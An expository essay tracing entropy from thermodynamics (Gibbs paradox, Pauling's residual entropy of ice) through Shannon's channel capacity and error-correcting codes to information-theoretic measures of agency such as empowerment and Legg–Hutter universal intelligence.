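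Counting states also makes the second law a statement about probability. The laws of mechanics allow all the molecules of the expanded gas to return to the first vessel. But with 100 molecules, the chance of finding them all there at a given moment is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰, and it is far smaller for a mole, which has 6 × 10²³ molecules. Gibbs wrote in the 1870s that the impossibility of such a decrease in entropy "seems to be reduced to improbability".

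Marian Smoluchowski imagined collecting these lucky accidents with a trapdoor on a spring so light that fast molecules could push through it in one direction and none could return. This would separate hot gas from cold without any work. Norton (2026), in *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken*, explains that the device fails because a door that light is itself jostled by heat and flaps about, letting molecules through both ways. Other physicists explain the failure of such devices by the entropy cost of acquiring or erasing information. Norton thinks that account is superfluous, and that Shannon's entropy, which has Gibbs's form without the *k*, is a different quantity from thermodynamic entropy.

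### Checking the count against the heat

Heat measurements and counting are independent ways to find an entropy, so comparing them is a severe test. Clausius's definition gives only differences in entropy, while a count gives a total, so the comparison needs a starting point. The third law of thermodynamics, which began with Walther Nernst, supplies one. A perfect crystal at absolute zero has only one arrangement, so W = 1 and the entropy is zero. Adding up Q/T from as near absolute zero as possible then gives a total. According to LibreTexts' *Measuring the Entropy*, the totals for simple gases agree very well with those calculated from the structure of their molecules.

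Otto Sackur and Hugo Tetrode made an early comparison of this kind in 1912. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so one cannot count the microstates of a gas without deciding how finely to divide them. They divided the range of position and momentum (mass times velocity) into cells of size *h*, Planck's constant, which physicists knew from the study of radiation. For N atoms of mass *m* in a volume V this gives

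S = N*k* [ln((V/N)(2π*mk*T/*h*²)^(3/2)) + 5/2]

Everything in the formula except *h* was known for mercury vapour, whose atoms move singly, so Sackur and Tetrode could calculate *h* from heat data on mercury. Grimus (2011), in *On the 100th anniversary of the Sackur-Tetrode equation*, reports that their value compared satisfactorily with Planck's. This is impressive because Planck's value came from the colour of light from hot bodies, which has no obvious connection to boiling mercury. Paños Expósito (2014) later found that data for neon, argon, krypton and mercury fit the equation if one assumes a strong form of the third law.

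In 1933 William Giauque and Muriel Ashley calculated the entropy of water vapour from its spectrum, which shows the energies at which the molecules can rotate and vibrate. Their value was higher than the total from heat measurements. They suggested that some of the molecules keep rotating in ice even at very low temperatures, which would account for a gap of 1.03 calories per kelvin per mole (a calorie is about 4.18 joules).

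Pauling (1935), in *The Structure and Entropy of Ice and of Other Crystals*, gave a different explanation. Each oxygen atom in ice has four oxygen neighbours, with one hydrogen atom between it and each neighbour, always closer to one of the two oxygens. Since ice consists of water molecules, every oxygen must have exactly two hydrogens close to it, but many arrangements satisfy this rule. When ice cools, it gets stuck in one of them at random, so some entropy remains near absolute zero that no heat measurement can detect.

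Pauling estimated the number of arrangements as follows. A crystal of N molecules has 2N hydrogens with two positions each, which makes 2²ᴺ = 4ᴺ arrangements if we ignore the rule. The four hydrogens around one oxygen have 16 arrangements, and in 6 of these exactly two hydrogens are close. If each oxygen independently rules out all but 6/16 of the arrangements, then

W = 4ᴺ × (6/16)ᴺ = (3/2)ᴺ

The leftover entropy is *k* ln W. For one mole, this is R ln(3/2) = 0.805 calories per kelvin, where R is the gas constant. The best value for the gap at the time was 0.87.

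Giauque disagreed with Pauling about the cause, and he and John Stout measured the heat capacity of ice again. They did this partly to find out whether slow cooling would let the ice settle into a regular arrangement and close the gap. They sealed 72 grams of very pure water in a copper vessel, froze it, and cooled it to 90 K over six and a half days. Lecture slides from the University of California, Santa Barbara reproduce Giauque and Stout's 1936 calculation.

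| Stage | Entropy gained (calories per kelvin per mole) |
|---|---|
| Ice, 0 to 10 K (extrapolated) | 0.022 |
| Ice, 10 to 273.1 K | 9.081 |
| Melting | 5.257 |
| Water, 273.1 to 298.1 K | 1.580 |
| Evaporation | 35.220 |
| Compression of the vapour to one atmosphere, with a small correction | −6.88 |
| Total from heat | 44.28 ± 0.05 |
| Total from the spectrum | 45.10 |

The gap is 0.82 ± 0.05. Pauling's 0.805 is well within the error, while Giauque's proposed 1.03 differs from the measured value by about four times the error. Pauling knew roughly how large the gap was before he counted, so this was not a blind prediction. But his formula has no adjustable constant, and the better measurement was closer to his value than the earlier one.

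Pauling's count is an approximation, because the oxygens do not rule out arrangements independently of one another. Berg, Muguruma and Okamoto calculated the correction by computer in *Residual Entropy of Ordinary Ice from Multicanonical Simulations*. They estimate that detecting it would require a measurement about ten times more accurate than the one made in 1936.

### Whose states?

An obvious objection is that W depends on which microstates we group together. Gibbs raised the classic case in the 1870s. A partition separates two half-mole samples of gas at the same temperature and pressure, and is then removed. If the gases are different, each spreads into twice its volume and the entropy rises by R ln 2, our 5.76 joules per kelvin. The rise is just as large when the gases are nearly identical as when they are very different, but it drops abruptly to zero when they are the same, which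 is known as the Gibbs paradox.

Textbooks usually resolve the Gibbs paradox with quantum theory, in which swapping two identical particles does not produce a new state. Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, argues that Gibbs had already resolved it without quantum theory. Entropy is a property of the macrostate, which is defined by variables that people choose. Returning two different gases to their original sides after they mix takes work, but when a gas mixes with itself, putting the partition back is enough, because nobody was tracking which molecule came from where.

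Jaynes imagines that argon is two gases, which differ only in that one can pass through an undiscovered element. Today we say that mixing two samples of argon leaves the entropy unchanged, and every measurement we can make is consistent with this. A later chemist might have one piston made of the new element and another made of a second element that lets only the other gas through. That chemist would say that mixing the two gases raises the entropy by 5.76 joules per kelvin, and could prove it by getting 1,729 joules of work from the mixing at 300 K. To us this would look like heat turning entirely into work, in violation of the second law. Jaynes therefore states the law more cautiously, saying that nobody can reliably lower the entropy by manipulating only the variables used to define it.

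Versteegh and Dieks (2011), in *The Gibbs paradox and the distinguishability of identical particles*, reject this treatment of identical particles. They hold that identical classical particles are distinguishable, and that counting them as such gives an entropy that is not proportional to the amount of gas. Jaynes would reply that Clausius's definition does not settle whether entropy is proportional to the amount of gas, since it only compares states of the same sealed sample.

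A related problem is that if we apply Gibbs's formula to the exact probabilities of all the positions and velocities in an isolated gas, the laws of mechanics keep the entropy constant, even while the gas expands into an empty vessel. Gibbs avoided this by averaging the probabilities over small cells, much as stirred dye looks uniform from a distance, but the size of the cells is arbitrary. Jaynes preferred to recalculate the probabilities after the expansion from the energy and volume alone, choosing those with the highest entropy. McGlynn defends this approach and regrets that physicists seem largely to have forgotten it.

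So entropy passes the test of being fixed without arbitrary choices only once people have said which variables they are using. That is enough for laboratories to agree. Two laboratories that melt ice at the same pressure measure the same heat at the same temperature, whatever their staff believe about microstates. Giauque and Stout averaged the results of several groups and put the heat of melting at 1,435.7 calories per mole, with an error of 0.9, or less than a tenth of one per cent. If argon did turn out to be two gases, the extra entropy of the mixture would be the same before and after any experiment that did not separate them, so it would not affect the change in entropy.

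## Channel capacity, from telegraph engineering to codes that reach the limit

Telegraphs, like steam engines, worked for decades before anyone knew their limits. Samuel Morse's code of the 1830s saved time by giving E, the most common letter in English, a single dot. Later inventors found other, seemingly unrelated improvements. Edwin Armstrong showed in 1936 that radio could overcome noise by using a wider range of frequencies than the message needed. In 1939 Homer Dudley described the vocoder, which sent slow control signals to a talking machine at the other end and so used a narrower range of frequencies than speech itself occupies. Pierce was a colleague of Shannon's at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company. In *The Early Days of Information Theory*, he recalls that engineers had no measure of the commodity they were dealing with (Pierce, 1973).

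Two engineers had come close. Harry Nyquist, in *Certain Factors Affecting Telegraph Speed* (1924), studied how the shape of the signal and the choice of code affect how fast a telegraph can transmit "intelligence". If the line carries *m* different strengths of current, the speed is

W = K log *m*

where K depends on how many times a second the current can change. Going from two strengths to four doubles the speed, and going to eight triples it. Nyquist also found that a given signalling rate needs a certain bandwidth, which is the width of the range of frequencies a line can carry.

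In *Transmission of Information* (1928), Ralph Hartley wanted a measure of information based on physical rather than psychological considerations. A message of *n* symbols from an alphabet of *s* symbols is one of *s*ⁿ possible messages, and Hartley took the logarithm of that number, *n* log *s*, as his measure. A ten-letter telegram therefore carries 10 × log₂ 26, or about 47 bits, whether or not the reader learns anything new from it.

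Hartley's measure gives ten Es as much information as ten Qs, so it doesn't account for the time Morse had already saved by giving common letters shorter codes. Both Hartley's and Nyquist's formulas also leave out noise. Nyquist's allows a million strengths of current, although noise on a real line would keep the receiver from telling them apart. Thornton Fry, who led the mathematicians at Bell Laboratories, remembered pointing out this omission to Shannon, but Shannon did not recall the conversation.

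### A measure of uncertainty

Shannon began by leaving out meaning. An engineer has to build a system that works for any message the sender might choose, so only the set of possible messages and their probabilities matter. He then looked for a measure H of how uncertain one is about which of several events will happen, and set three conditions:

1. H changes continuously as the probabilities change.
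2. If all the events are equally likely, H is larger when there are more of them.
3. If someone makes a choice in two stages, H for the whole choice is H for the first stage plus the average H for the second.

The third condition largely determines the formula for H. Choosing among eight equally likely things is equivalent to making three choices between two, so its uncertainty must be three times that of a single two-way choice. Shannon extended this reasoning to show that *n* equally likely events have an uncertainty proportional to log *n*. With base-2 logarithms, H is measured in bits.

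Unequal probabilities reduce to equal ones. Suppose three events have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Imagine six equally likely tickets, three of them for the first event, two for the second and one for the third. Drawing a ticket involves log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits of uncertainty. We could also find out the event first and then which of its tickets we drew. The second stage involves ½ log₂ 3 + ⅓ log₂ 2 = 1.126 bits on average, which leaves 1.459 bits for the first. The same calculation for any probabilities *p*ᵢ gives

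H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

In practice, engineers use H to count the likely messages. In a long message of N symbols, each symbol appears with a frequency close to its probability. About 2^(NH) messages therefore have nearly all the probability between them, and an engineer can number these and almost ignore the rest. For example, if a source produces the letters A, B, C and D independently, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, H is 1.75 bits per letter. The code 0, 10, 110, 111 uses an average of 1.75 binary digits per letter, and no code can have a lower average.

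The entropy of English is harder to measure because the probability of each letter depends on the letters before it. Shannon's first three estimates agreed on a redundancy of about 50 per cent, but they ignored long-range structure and so applied only to a simplified version of English. In a later experiment, published in 1951, he had a person guess the next letter of a text. Pierce reports that this put the entropy of English at about 1 bit per character, with bounds of 0.6 and 1.3. Since the maximum for 26 letters and a space is 4.75 bits, the redundancy is closer to 80 per cent. Pierce adds that the probabilities of English text do not exist in any precise sense.

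### Mutual information and capacity

To calculate how much information a noisy line delivers, Shannon subtracted the uncertainty about the message that remains after the signal has arrived from the rate at which information is sent. He considered a line that carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. The remaining uncertainty is 0.081 bits per digit, so the line delivers 919 bits a second. Subtracting only the ten wrong digits would give 990, which is too high because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. The same subtraction would give 500 bits a second for a line that gets half its digits wrong, although the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin.

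The modern name for what gets through is mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here X is what the sender transmits, Y is what arrives, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X for someone who knows Y. It also equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), which is often easier to calculate. Mutual information depends partly on how the sender uses the channel. To get a number that belongs to the channel alone, Shannon took the maximum over all possible probabilities of the inputs, and called this the capacity:

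C = max I(X;Y)

Take a channel that flips 11 per cent of binary digits at random. For someone who knows which digit went in, the uncertainty about what comes out is

H(Y|X) = −0.11 log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 log₂ 0.89 = 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 bits

H(Y) reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often. The capacity is therefore 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 bits per digit. A sender who used 0 for 90 per cent of the digits would lower H(Y) to 0.70 and transmit only 0.20 bits per digit.

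For a telephone line or a radio link, suppose the signal has average power P and the noise has power N, spread evenly over a bandwidth W. Shannon showed that

C = W log₂(1 + P/N)

A line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise has a capacity of 3,000 × log₂ 1,001, or about 29,900 bits per second. Doubling the power adds only about 3,000 bits per second. Doubling the bandwidth adds much more, even though it also doubles the noise. The wider line could carry the original 29,900 bits per second with about a sixteenth of the power, which explains Armstrong's discovery that extra bandwidth can overcome noise.

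Modems, which send computer data over telephone lines, reached 28,800 and then 33,600 bits per second in the 1990s, on lines with somewhat more bandwidth or less noise than our example. Modems that received 56,000 bits per second soon followed. They stayed within Shannon's limit because telephone networks had become largely digital, so data from an internet provider avoided some of the noise that engineers had included in the calculation. Capacity is exact for a mathematical model of a channel, but engineers still have to check that the model fits the actual line.

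### The coding theorem

The obvious way to reduce errors from noise is repetition. On the channel that flips 11 per cent of digits, the sender can transmit each digit 25 times and the receiver take a majority vote. This brings the error rate below one in a million, but the message takes 25 times as long. Bringing the error rate closer to zero this way takes ever more repetition, so the transmission rate also falls towards zero.

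Shannon proved this wrong by showing that codes can make errors as rare as desired at any rate below capacity, but not above it. On this channel, a long message therefore needs only slightly more than two transmitted digits per message digit, however low the required error rate.

The proof chooses a code at random. For a block of 1,000 digits on the same channel, it goes roughly as follows:

1. The noise flips about 110 of the digits. There are about 2⁵⁰⁰ likely ways for this to happen, since each digit adds half a bit of uncertainty. Any block that arrives could therefore have come from about 2⁵⁰⁰ different blocks.
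2. The sender and receiver agree in advance on 2⁴⁰⁰ codewords, one for each message of 400 digits. They pick them at random from the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible blocks.
3. Any given block has a chance of 2⁴⁰⁰/2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ of being a codeword. Among the 2⁵⁰⁰ blocks that could have produced what arrived, the expected number of wrong codewords is 2⁵⁰⁰ × 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The receiver will almost certainly find only the right one.
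4. With 2⁶⁰⁰ codewords, the expected number of wrong ones would be 2¹⁰⁰, and the receiver could not pick out the right one.

The changeover comes at 2⁵⁰⁰ codewords, or half a bit per digit, which is the capacity. The argument is only approximate for blocks this short. In roughly one block in five thousand, the noise flips far enough above 110 digits that the receiver may choose the wrong codeword, but longer blocks make this as rare as one likes.

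Shannon averaged the error rate over all the codes one could pick this way. The average is tiny, so at least one code must have a tiny error rate, and nearly all of them do. But nobody could use such a code, because the codebook in our example has about 10¹²⁰ entries and the receiver would have to compare each block with all of them. Shannon acknowledged that nobody had explicitly described a series of codes approaching the limit, except in trivial or special cases. He suspected this was related to the difficulty of constructing anything that closely resembles a random sequence.

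Shannon gave one practical code, devised by his colleague Richard Hamming. It puts four message digits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a block of seven. The sender chooses the other three digits so that each of these groups of positions contains an even number of ones: 4, 5, 6, 7; 2, 3, 6, 7; and 1, 3, 5, 7. The receiver checks the groups in that order, writing 0 for an even count and 1 for an odd one, and reads the result as a binary number. If only digit 6 has flipped, the first two groups are odd and the third is even. This gives 110, which is 6 in binary, so the receiver corrects digit 6.

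If the noise flips at most one digit in each block of seven, and the eight possibilities (no flip, or a flip in any one of the seven positions) are equally likely, the capacity is 4/7 of a bit per digit and Hamming's code reaches it exactly. On our channel, the code fails for about 17 per cent of blocks because two or more digits flip. By the theorem, no code at that rate can make failures arbitrarily rare on our channel, because 4/7 is more than the channel's capacity of half a bit per digit.

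### Sixty years of approach

For a long time the theorem had little practical effect. The mathematician Joseph Doob wrote in a review of Shannon's paper that it was "not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable". In *Editorial*, Doob (1959) still found remarkably few theoretical results in the field. In 1973 Pierce thought error-correcting codes were most useful in rare cases, such as transmissions from the Mariner spacecraft. Even in the 1980s, codes for deep-space probes typically needed at least 50% more power than the theoretical minimum.

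Robert Gallager had found a much better method in his 1960 doctoral thesis at MIT. His low-density parity-check codes use even-number checks like Hamming's, but the blocks are long and each check covers only a few digits. The receiver starts with a probability that each digit is a 1. It then uses each check to revise the probability for each digit in that check, based on the other digits in it, and repeats this many times. Computers of the period were too slow for long blocks, and most engineers forgot the codes.

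In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima announced turbo codes. The sender encodes the message with a simple code, shuffles the digits and encodes them again. The receiver has a decoder for each version, and the two pass probabilities back and forth until they settle. With blocks of about 65,000 digits and 18 rounds of decoding, the error rate was one in 100,000 at about 12 per cent (half a decibel) more power than the theoretical minimum for that kind of signal.

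The success of turbo codes revived interest in Gallager's low-density parity-check codes. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung, David Forney, Thomas Richardson and Rüdiger Urbanke simulated one with blocks of ten million digits. At an error rate of one in a million, it came within 0.04 decibels of the limit, which means it needed about 1 per cent more power than the minimum.

These results came from simulation and approximate analysis. In 2009 Erdal Arıkan published polar codes, which are quick to encode and decode, and proved that they reach capacity on every binary channel that treats 0 and 1 symmetrically. On a channel that erases half the digits at random, for example, the sender encodes two digits by transmitting a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match, and then transmitting the second digit itself. The receiver needs both transmissions to work out the first digit, so that digit is lost with probability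 3/4. Once the first digit is known, either transmission gives the second, which is therefore lost with probability only 1/4. Repeating the step on pairs of digits with equal loss probabilities gives probabilities of 15/16, 9/16, 7/16 and 1/16. The average is always 1/2, but after many rounds almost every digit is either nearly certain to arrive or nearly certain to be lost. The sender puts the message in the reliable half and fixed digits in the rest.

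Polar codes approach the limit slowly as blocks get longer, and at first they did worse than the other two kinds at practical lengths. Improved decoding has since made them competitive for short messages. The 5G mobile standard uses polar codes for control signals and low-density parity-check codes for data.

Engineers therefore worked for decades towards a limit that no practical code had come near, and they could always calculate the remaining gap. They needed Shannon's theorem as well as the formula to know this. Hartley had a logarithmic measure twenty years before Shannon, but Pierce judged that it did little to solve hard problems. Norbert Wiener, William Tuller and others independently found formulas like W log₂(1 + P/N), though Shannon noted that they interpreted them somewhat differently. Pierce says entropy and capacity are important because "they are related by a theorem". He compares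 the result to thermodynamics, since inventors stopped proposing the coding equivalent of perpetual motion machines.

### Is it the same entropy?

Shannon called H "entropy" because it has the same form as Gibbs's formula for the entropy of a gas. *Information, meaning and physics* (Anta, 2023) repeats a story that John von Neumann suggested the name, partly because nobody really knows what entropy is, so Shannon would always have the advantage in a debate.

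Norton argues that the shared formula is no evidence of a deep connection. The formula measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, much as the variance does, and variances appear in many unrelated subjects. Norton's example is a single molecule in a box. When the molecule moves freely, the probability of each position reflects how often the molecule is there, and the same motion produces the pressure on the walls. A partition can instead trap the molecule in the left or right half to store a 0 or a 1. Someone who does not know which half it is in will give each a probability of 1/2, and the formula gives one bit. But this probability describes only that person's ignorance, because the molecule stays in one half, as it must for the memory to work.

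Others think Shannon's entropy and thermodynamic entropy are really connected. Warren Weaver, in his commentary for Shannon and Weaver's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), traced Shannon's work back to Boltzmann's observation that entropy is related to "missing information" about a physical system. Leo Szilard had argued in 1929 that a being who sorts molecules must create at least *k* ln 2 of entropy for each bit it learns about where they are. Rolf Landauer later argued that the entropy comes from erasing the bit. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested Landauer's claim with a microscopic bead in a trap with two resting places. As they erased the bit stored in the bead's position more slowly, the average heat released fell towards *kT* ln 2, the minimum Landauer had predicted.

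Norton objects that the two traditions disagree about where the entropy arises, and that both overlook a larger source of it. Random thermal motion tends to undo each step of a molecular machine. Making a step 20 times as likely to finish as to reverse creates *k* ln 20 of entropy, or about 3*k*, while *k* ln 2 is about 0.69*k*.

The coding theorem does not depend on how this dispute is settled. Landauer could be right about erasure even if Norton is right about the formula. Supporters of the connection needed a physical argument about memory devices and then an experiment, and neither follows from the resemblance between two equations.

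### The British measures

In Britain, "information theory" at first meant the study of how scientists learn from measurement. In 1946 the physicist Dennis Gabor pointed out that measuring a signal's frequency more precisely requires observing it for longer. A chart of frequency against time therefore divides into cells of a minimum size, which Gabor called logons. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz offers about 3,000 logons a second, however noisy it is. Shannon's formula also gives how much information each logon can carry, which was about 10 bits in our example.

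Donald MacKay of King's College London added a second unit, the metron, based on the statistician Ronald Fisher's measure of information. Fisher's measure is roughly the reciprocal of the variance, so halving the spread of a set of readings quadruples the measure. At a symposium in London in 1950, MacKay proposed a general theory that would combine Gabor's and Fisher's measures with Shannon's and also include meaning.

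Anta describes how the proposal lost influence. In 1953 Robert Fano of MIT wrote that "information theory" now covered four subjects that nobody could combine, the last of which was "miscellaneous speculations". Gabor was wary of MacKay's vague use of the word "information". By the mid-1950s, physicists such as Léon Brillouin were pursuing the British aim of explaining measurement, but they presented their work as an application of Shannon's theory. Anta argues that Brillouin used "information" to mean an observer's knowledge. MacKay did not publish his theory as a book until 1969.

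Anta attributes much of this to the prestige and momentum of Shannon's theory. That is probably part of the explanation, but the separate British measures also did better than MacKay's combination of them. In the 1940s statisticians proved that Fisher's information sets a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate, and they still use it for that purpose. Gabor's cells also rest on a mathematical limit and remain standard in signal analysis. MacKay's general theory had no comparable result. Some researchers still want to measure meaning, however. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Shannon information and integrated information*, contrast Shannon's theory with a theory of consciousness in which meaning is a structure of causes and effects inside a system.

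### "The Bandwagon"

Shannon's theory soon spread beyond communication. In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the Institute of Radio Engineers' group on information theory, asked its members whether they should extend their interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon replied the next year with a short article, "The Bandwagon". Noll, in *Claude E. Shannon*, quotes his warning that the theory was "not necessarily relevant" to psychology, economics and other social sciences, and that it had "certainly been sold, if not oversold".

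Pierce's example of what could go wrong is Homer Jacobson's estimate, in 1950 and 1951, that the human ear has an information capacity of about 50,000 bits per second and the eye about 4.3 million. Pierce thought both figures unreasonably high and doubted what they meant. The coding theorem describes what engineers can achieve by choosing a code to suit a source and a channel. In the ear, biology has already fixed the code, and nobody knows the details of the source or of what the brain needs from it. There is a similar doubt about empowerment, a later measure that applies the capacity formula to the link between an agent's actions and its later observations. One can calculate a maximum in either case, but the theorem gives it a practical meaning only if someone or something can choose the code.

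## Agency measured as control and as general performance, from 2005

In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv applied Shannon's channel capacity to agents. They treated an agent's actions as the input to a channel and its later sensor readings as the output, and called the capacity of that channel "empowerment". Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use a corkscrew to illustrate the idea. Most people would rather own one, even with no bottle to open, because options are useful whatever they later want to do.

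In symbols, empowerment is

𝔈 = max I(A; S)

where A is a sequence of *n* actions and S is the sensor reading after the last one. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent could choose its sequences.

### Counting reachable squares

When chance plays no part, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one reading. Someone who knows the actions then has no uncertainty about the reading, so the capacity is the largest entropy the reading can have. For an agent that can reach N distinguishable states, this is log₂ N bits.

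The original example is an agent on a grid that can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. On open ground it can reach 5 squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach 3 squares, which gives 1.58 bits, and with walls on all four sides it has zero bits. In two steps on open ground, the 25 possible sequences of moves end on only 13 squares, so empowerment is 3.70 bits. In a 10 × 10 maze, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits (46 squares).

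If actions can go wrong, empowerment is the capacity of a noisy channel. An agent with two buttons, each of which has the other's effect 11 per cent of the time, has an empowerment of half a bit, like the binary channel in the previous section. This is harder to interpret than the 3.70 bits, which mean that the agent can pick any of 13 squares and be sure of getting there. The coding theorem applies to long series of uses, so the agent would have to face the same situation again and again to use it. If it presses a button only once, it still gets the wrong result 11 per cent of the time.

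Empowerment depends on the options available to an agent, not on what the agent actually does. A robot that has never moved has as much empowerment as an identical robot in the same place that is pursuing a goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the maximum in the formula as a way to score a state, not a model of what an agent will do.

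Some researchers also hypothesize that organisms without a specific goal act as if they were maximizing empowerment. Salge and colleagues concede that this hypothesis may be too general to test except in particular scenarios. An animal that kept returning to dead ends would seem to count against it, but a defender could reply that the animal's goal was to hide. In 2013, researchers also had very little experience applying empowerment to real robots, apart from a proof of principle on AIBO, Sony's robot dog.

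### Horizon and grain

Empowerment depends strongly on the horizon, the number of steps considered. With a horizon of one step, an agent in a small room can have the same empowerment as one in an open field. With 100 steps, an agent in the 10 × 10 maze can reach every square from every other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits everywhere and doesn't distinguish good positions from bad ones. Intermediate horizons are more informative. In the maze, squares with high five-step empowerment also tend to be closer on average to all the other squares. But a five-step calculation misses anything farther away, such as a movable box at six steps.

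Empowerment depends just as much on the choice of sensor. If the agent can push a box but cannot sense it, the box does not affect the agent's empowerment. Adding a sensor for the box raises empowerment near the box, even though the agent can do nothing new. A sensor that detects only which quarter of the maze the agent is in limits empowerment to 2 bits.

If position varies continuously and the sensor is perfect, empowerment can be infinite. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) therefore adds noise to the sensor readings. When the noise is small, halving it raises empowerment by about one bit for each dimension the agent controls. On a real robot, the hardware determines the noise, but someone still has to choose the time horizon.

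### Universal intelligence

Empowerment needs no goal, whereas Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, with a total reward of at most 1. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor. They argue that an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits its observations, so the test should on average reward agents that do.

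They rank several agents by argument alone. An agent that acts at random scores low, and so does the chess computer Deep Blue, which can only play chess. An agent that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after each observation scores higher than both. But it fails in an environment that rewards alternating between "up" and "down", where an agent that also remembers its previous action can succeed. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

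Nobody can compute the score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and K is itself uncomputable. To know that a program is the shortest, one must rule out all shorter ones, but no general method can tell whether a running program will ever finish. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test. For example, if "random" meant passing a particular list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

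A more serious problem is that K depends on the reference machine, the computer or language used for the programs. Switching machines changes K by no more than the length of a program that translates between them. This hardly matters when K measures the complexity of long strings, but here K is an exponent, so a 100-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰.

Suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game that takes 3 bits to describe and chess, which takes 10. A generalist earns 0.6 in the guessing game and 0.1 in chess, while a chess specialist earns 0.1 and 1 respectively. The generalist scores 0.6/8 + 0.1/1,024 = 0.075 and the specialist 0.1/8 + 1/1,024 = 0.013. On a machine where chess takes 3 bits to describe and the guessing game takes 10, the generalist scores 0.013 and the specialist 0.125.

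Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change agents' rankings, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that the effect can be extreme. For any computable behaviour, however foolish, some reference machine puts most of the weight on a world that gives no reward, forever, after the agent first departs from that behaviour. An agent that behaves this way scores close to the maximum on that machine, and a suitable choice of machine puts the original AIXI close to the minimum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" unless someone finds a natural reference machine, which nobody has done.

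The weights have other critics. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet the score depends almost entirely on those that take 100 or fewer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a runnable version of the measure. As test environments, they generated random programs in BF, a language with eight instructions, to which they added one that writes a random symbol. Longer programs are less likely to come up, so a plain average of the rewards gives simpler environments more weight. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond, which rules out programs that never finish.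 They ran each program twice, once with the sign of the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

Legg and Veness used the test to compare several artificial agents, so the approximation, unlike the original, is a measurement, though only of performance on short BF programs. They note that a language built around lists would favour agents good with lists. Running the same agents in a second, equally simple language would be a fair check, and a different ranking would count against the claim that the test measures general intelligence. Even a perfect version would measure only success at earning the reward, so an agent that skilfully pursued some other goal would score poorly.

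### Bits, work and energy

AIXI would need unlimited computation, and neither measure accounts for the resources an agent uses. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose dividing the empowerment an agent can achieve within an energy budget by that budget. If a robot's motors use 10 joules to give it 3.70 bits of empowerment, it gets 0.37 bits per joule. Including another 40 joules used by its computer lowers the figure to 0.074. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore want every report to state the energy counted, the horizon and the resolution of the sensors.

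They give no measured value of empowerment per joule. Their one worked example is about learning. It divides the improvement in text compression between two language models by the estimated extra energy used to train the larger one, which gives about 0.1 bits per joule. Landauer's minimum energy of *kT* ln 2 per bit suggests a ceiling of about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature. A device that exceeded this ceiling, with all its energy use counted, would refute the physics behind it, but current hardware is so far below the ceiling that no such test is in prospect.

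Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as

χ = W / I

where W is the goal-directed work an agent causes, compared with what would have happened had it been passive. I is the information it irreversibly processes, measured in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose a thermostat erases one bit, or 0.69 nats, when it switches on a furnace that burns a megajoule of gas to warm a room. If we credit it with all of that energy, it scores 1.4 million joules per nat. If we count a million bits that its chip erases in the process, it scores 1.4 joules per nat. Fagan would choose the system boundary and level of description that maximize χ together with a related ratio for preserved information. This probably favours any device with a small switch and a large effect.

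Measuring χ on a robot would require estimating I. Fagan suggests approaching this by measuring how different the robot's recorded states look when played backwards. The theory also implies that erasing information must use a minimum amount of some physical resource, and that this minimum depends on which physical quantity carries the entropy away. A device that used less would refute this. The 2012 experiment with a microscopic bead supports the limit for heat, but it is not evidence that χ measures intelligence.

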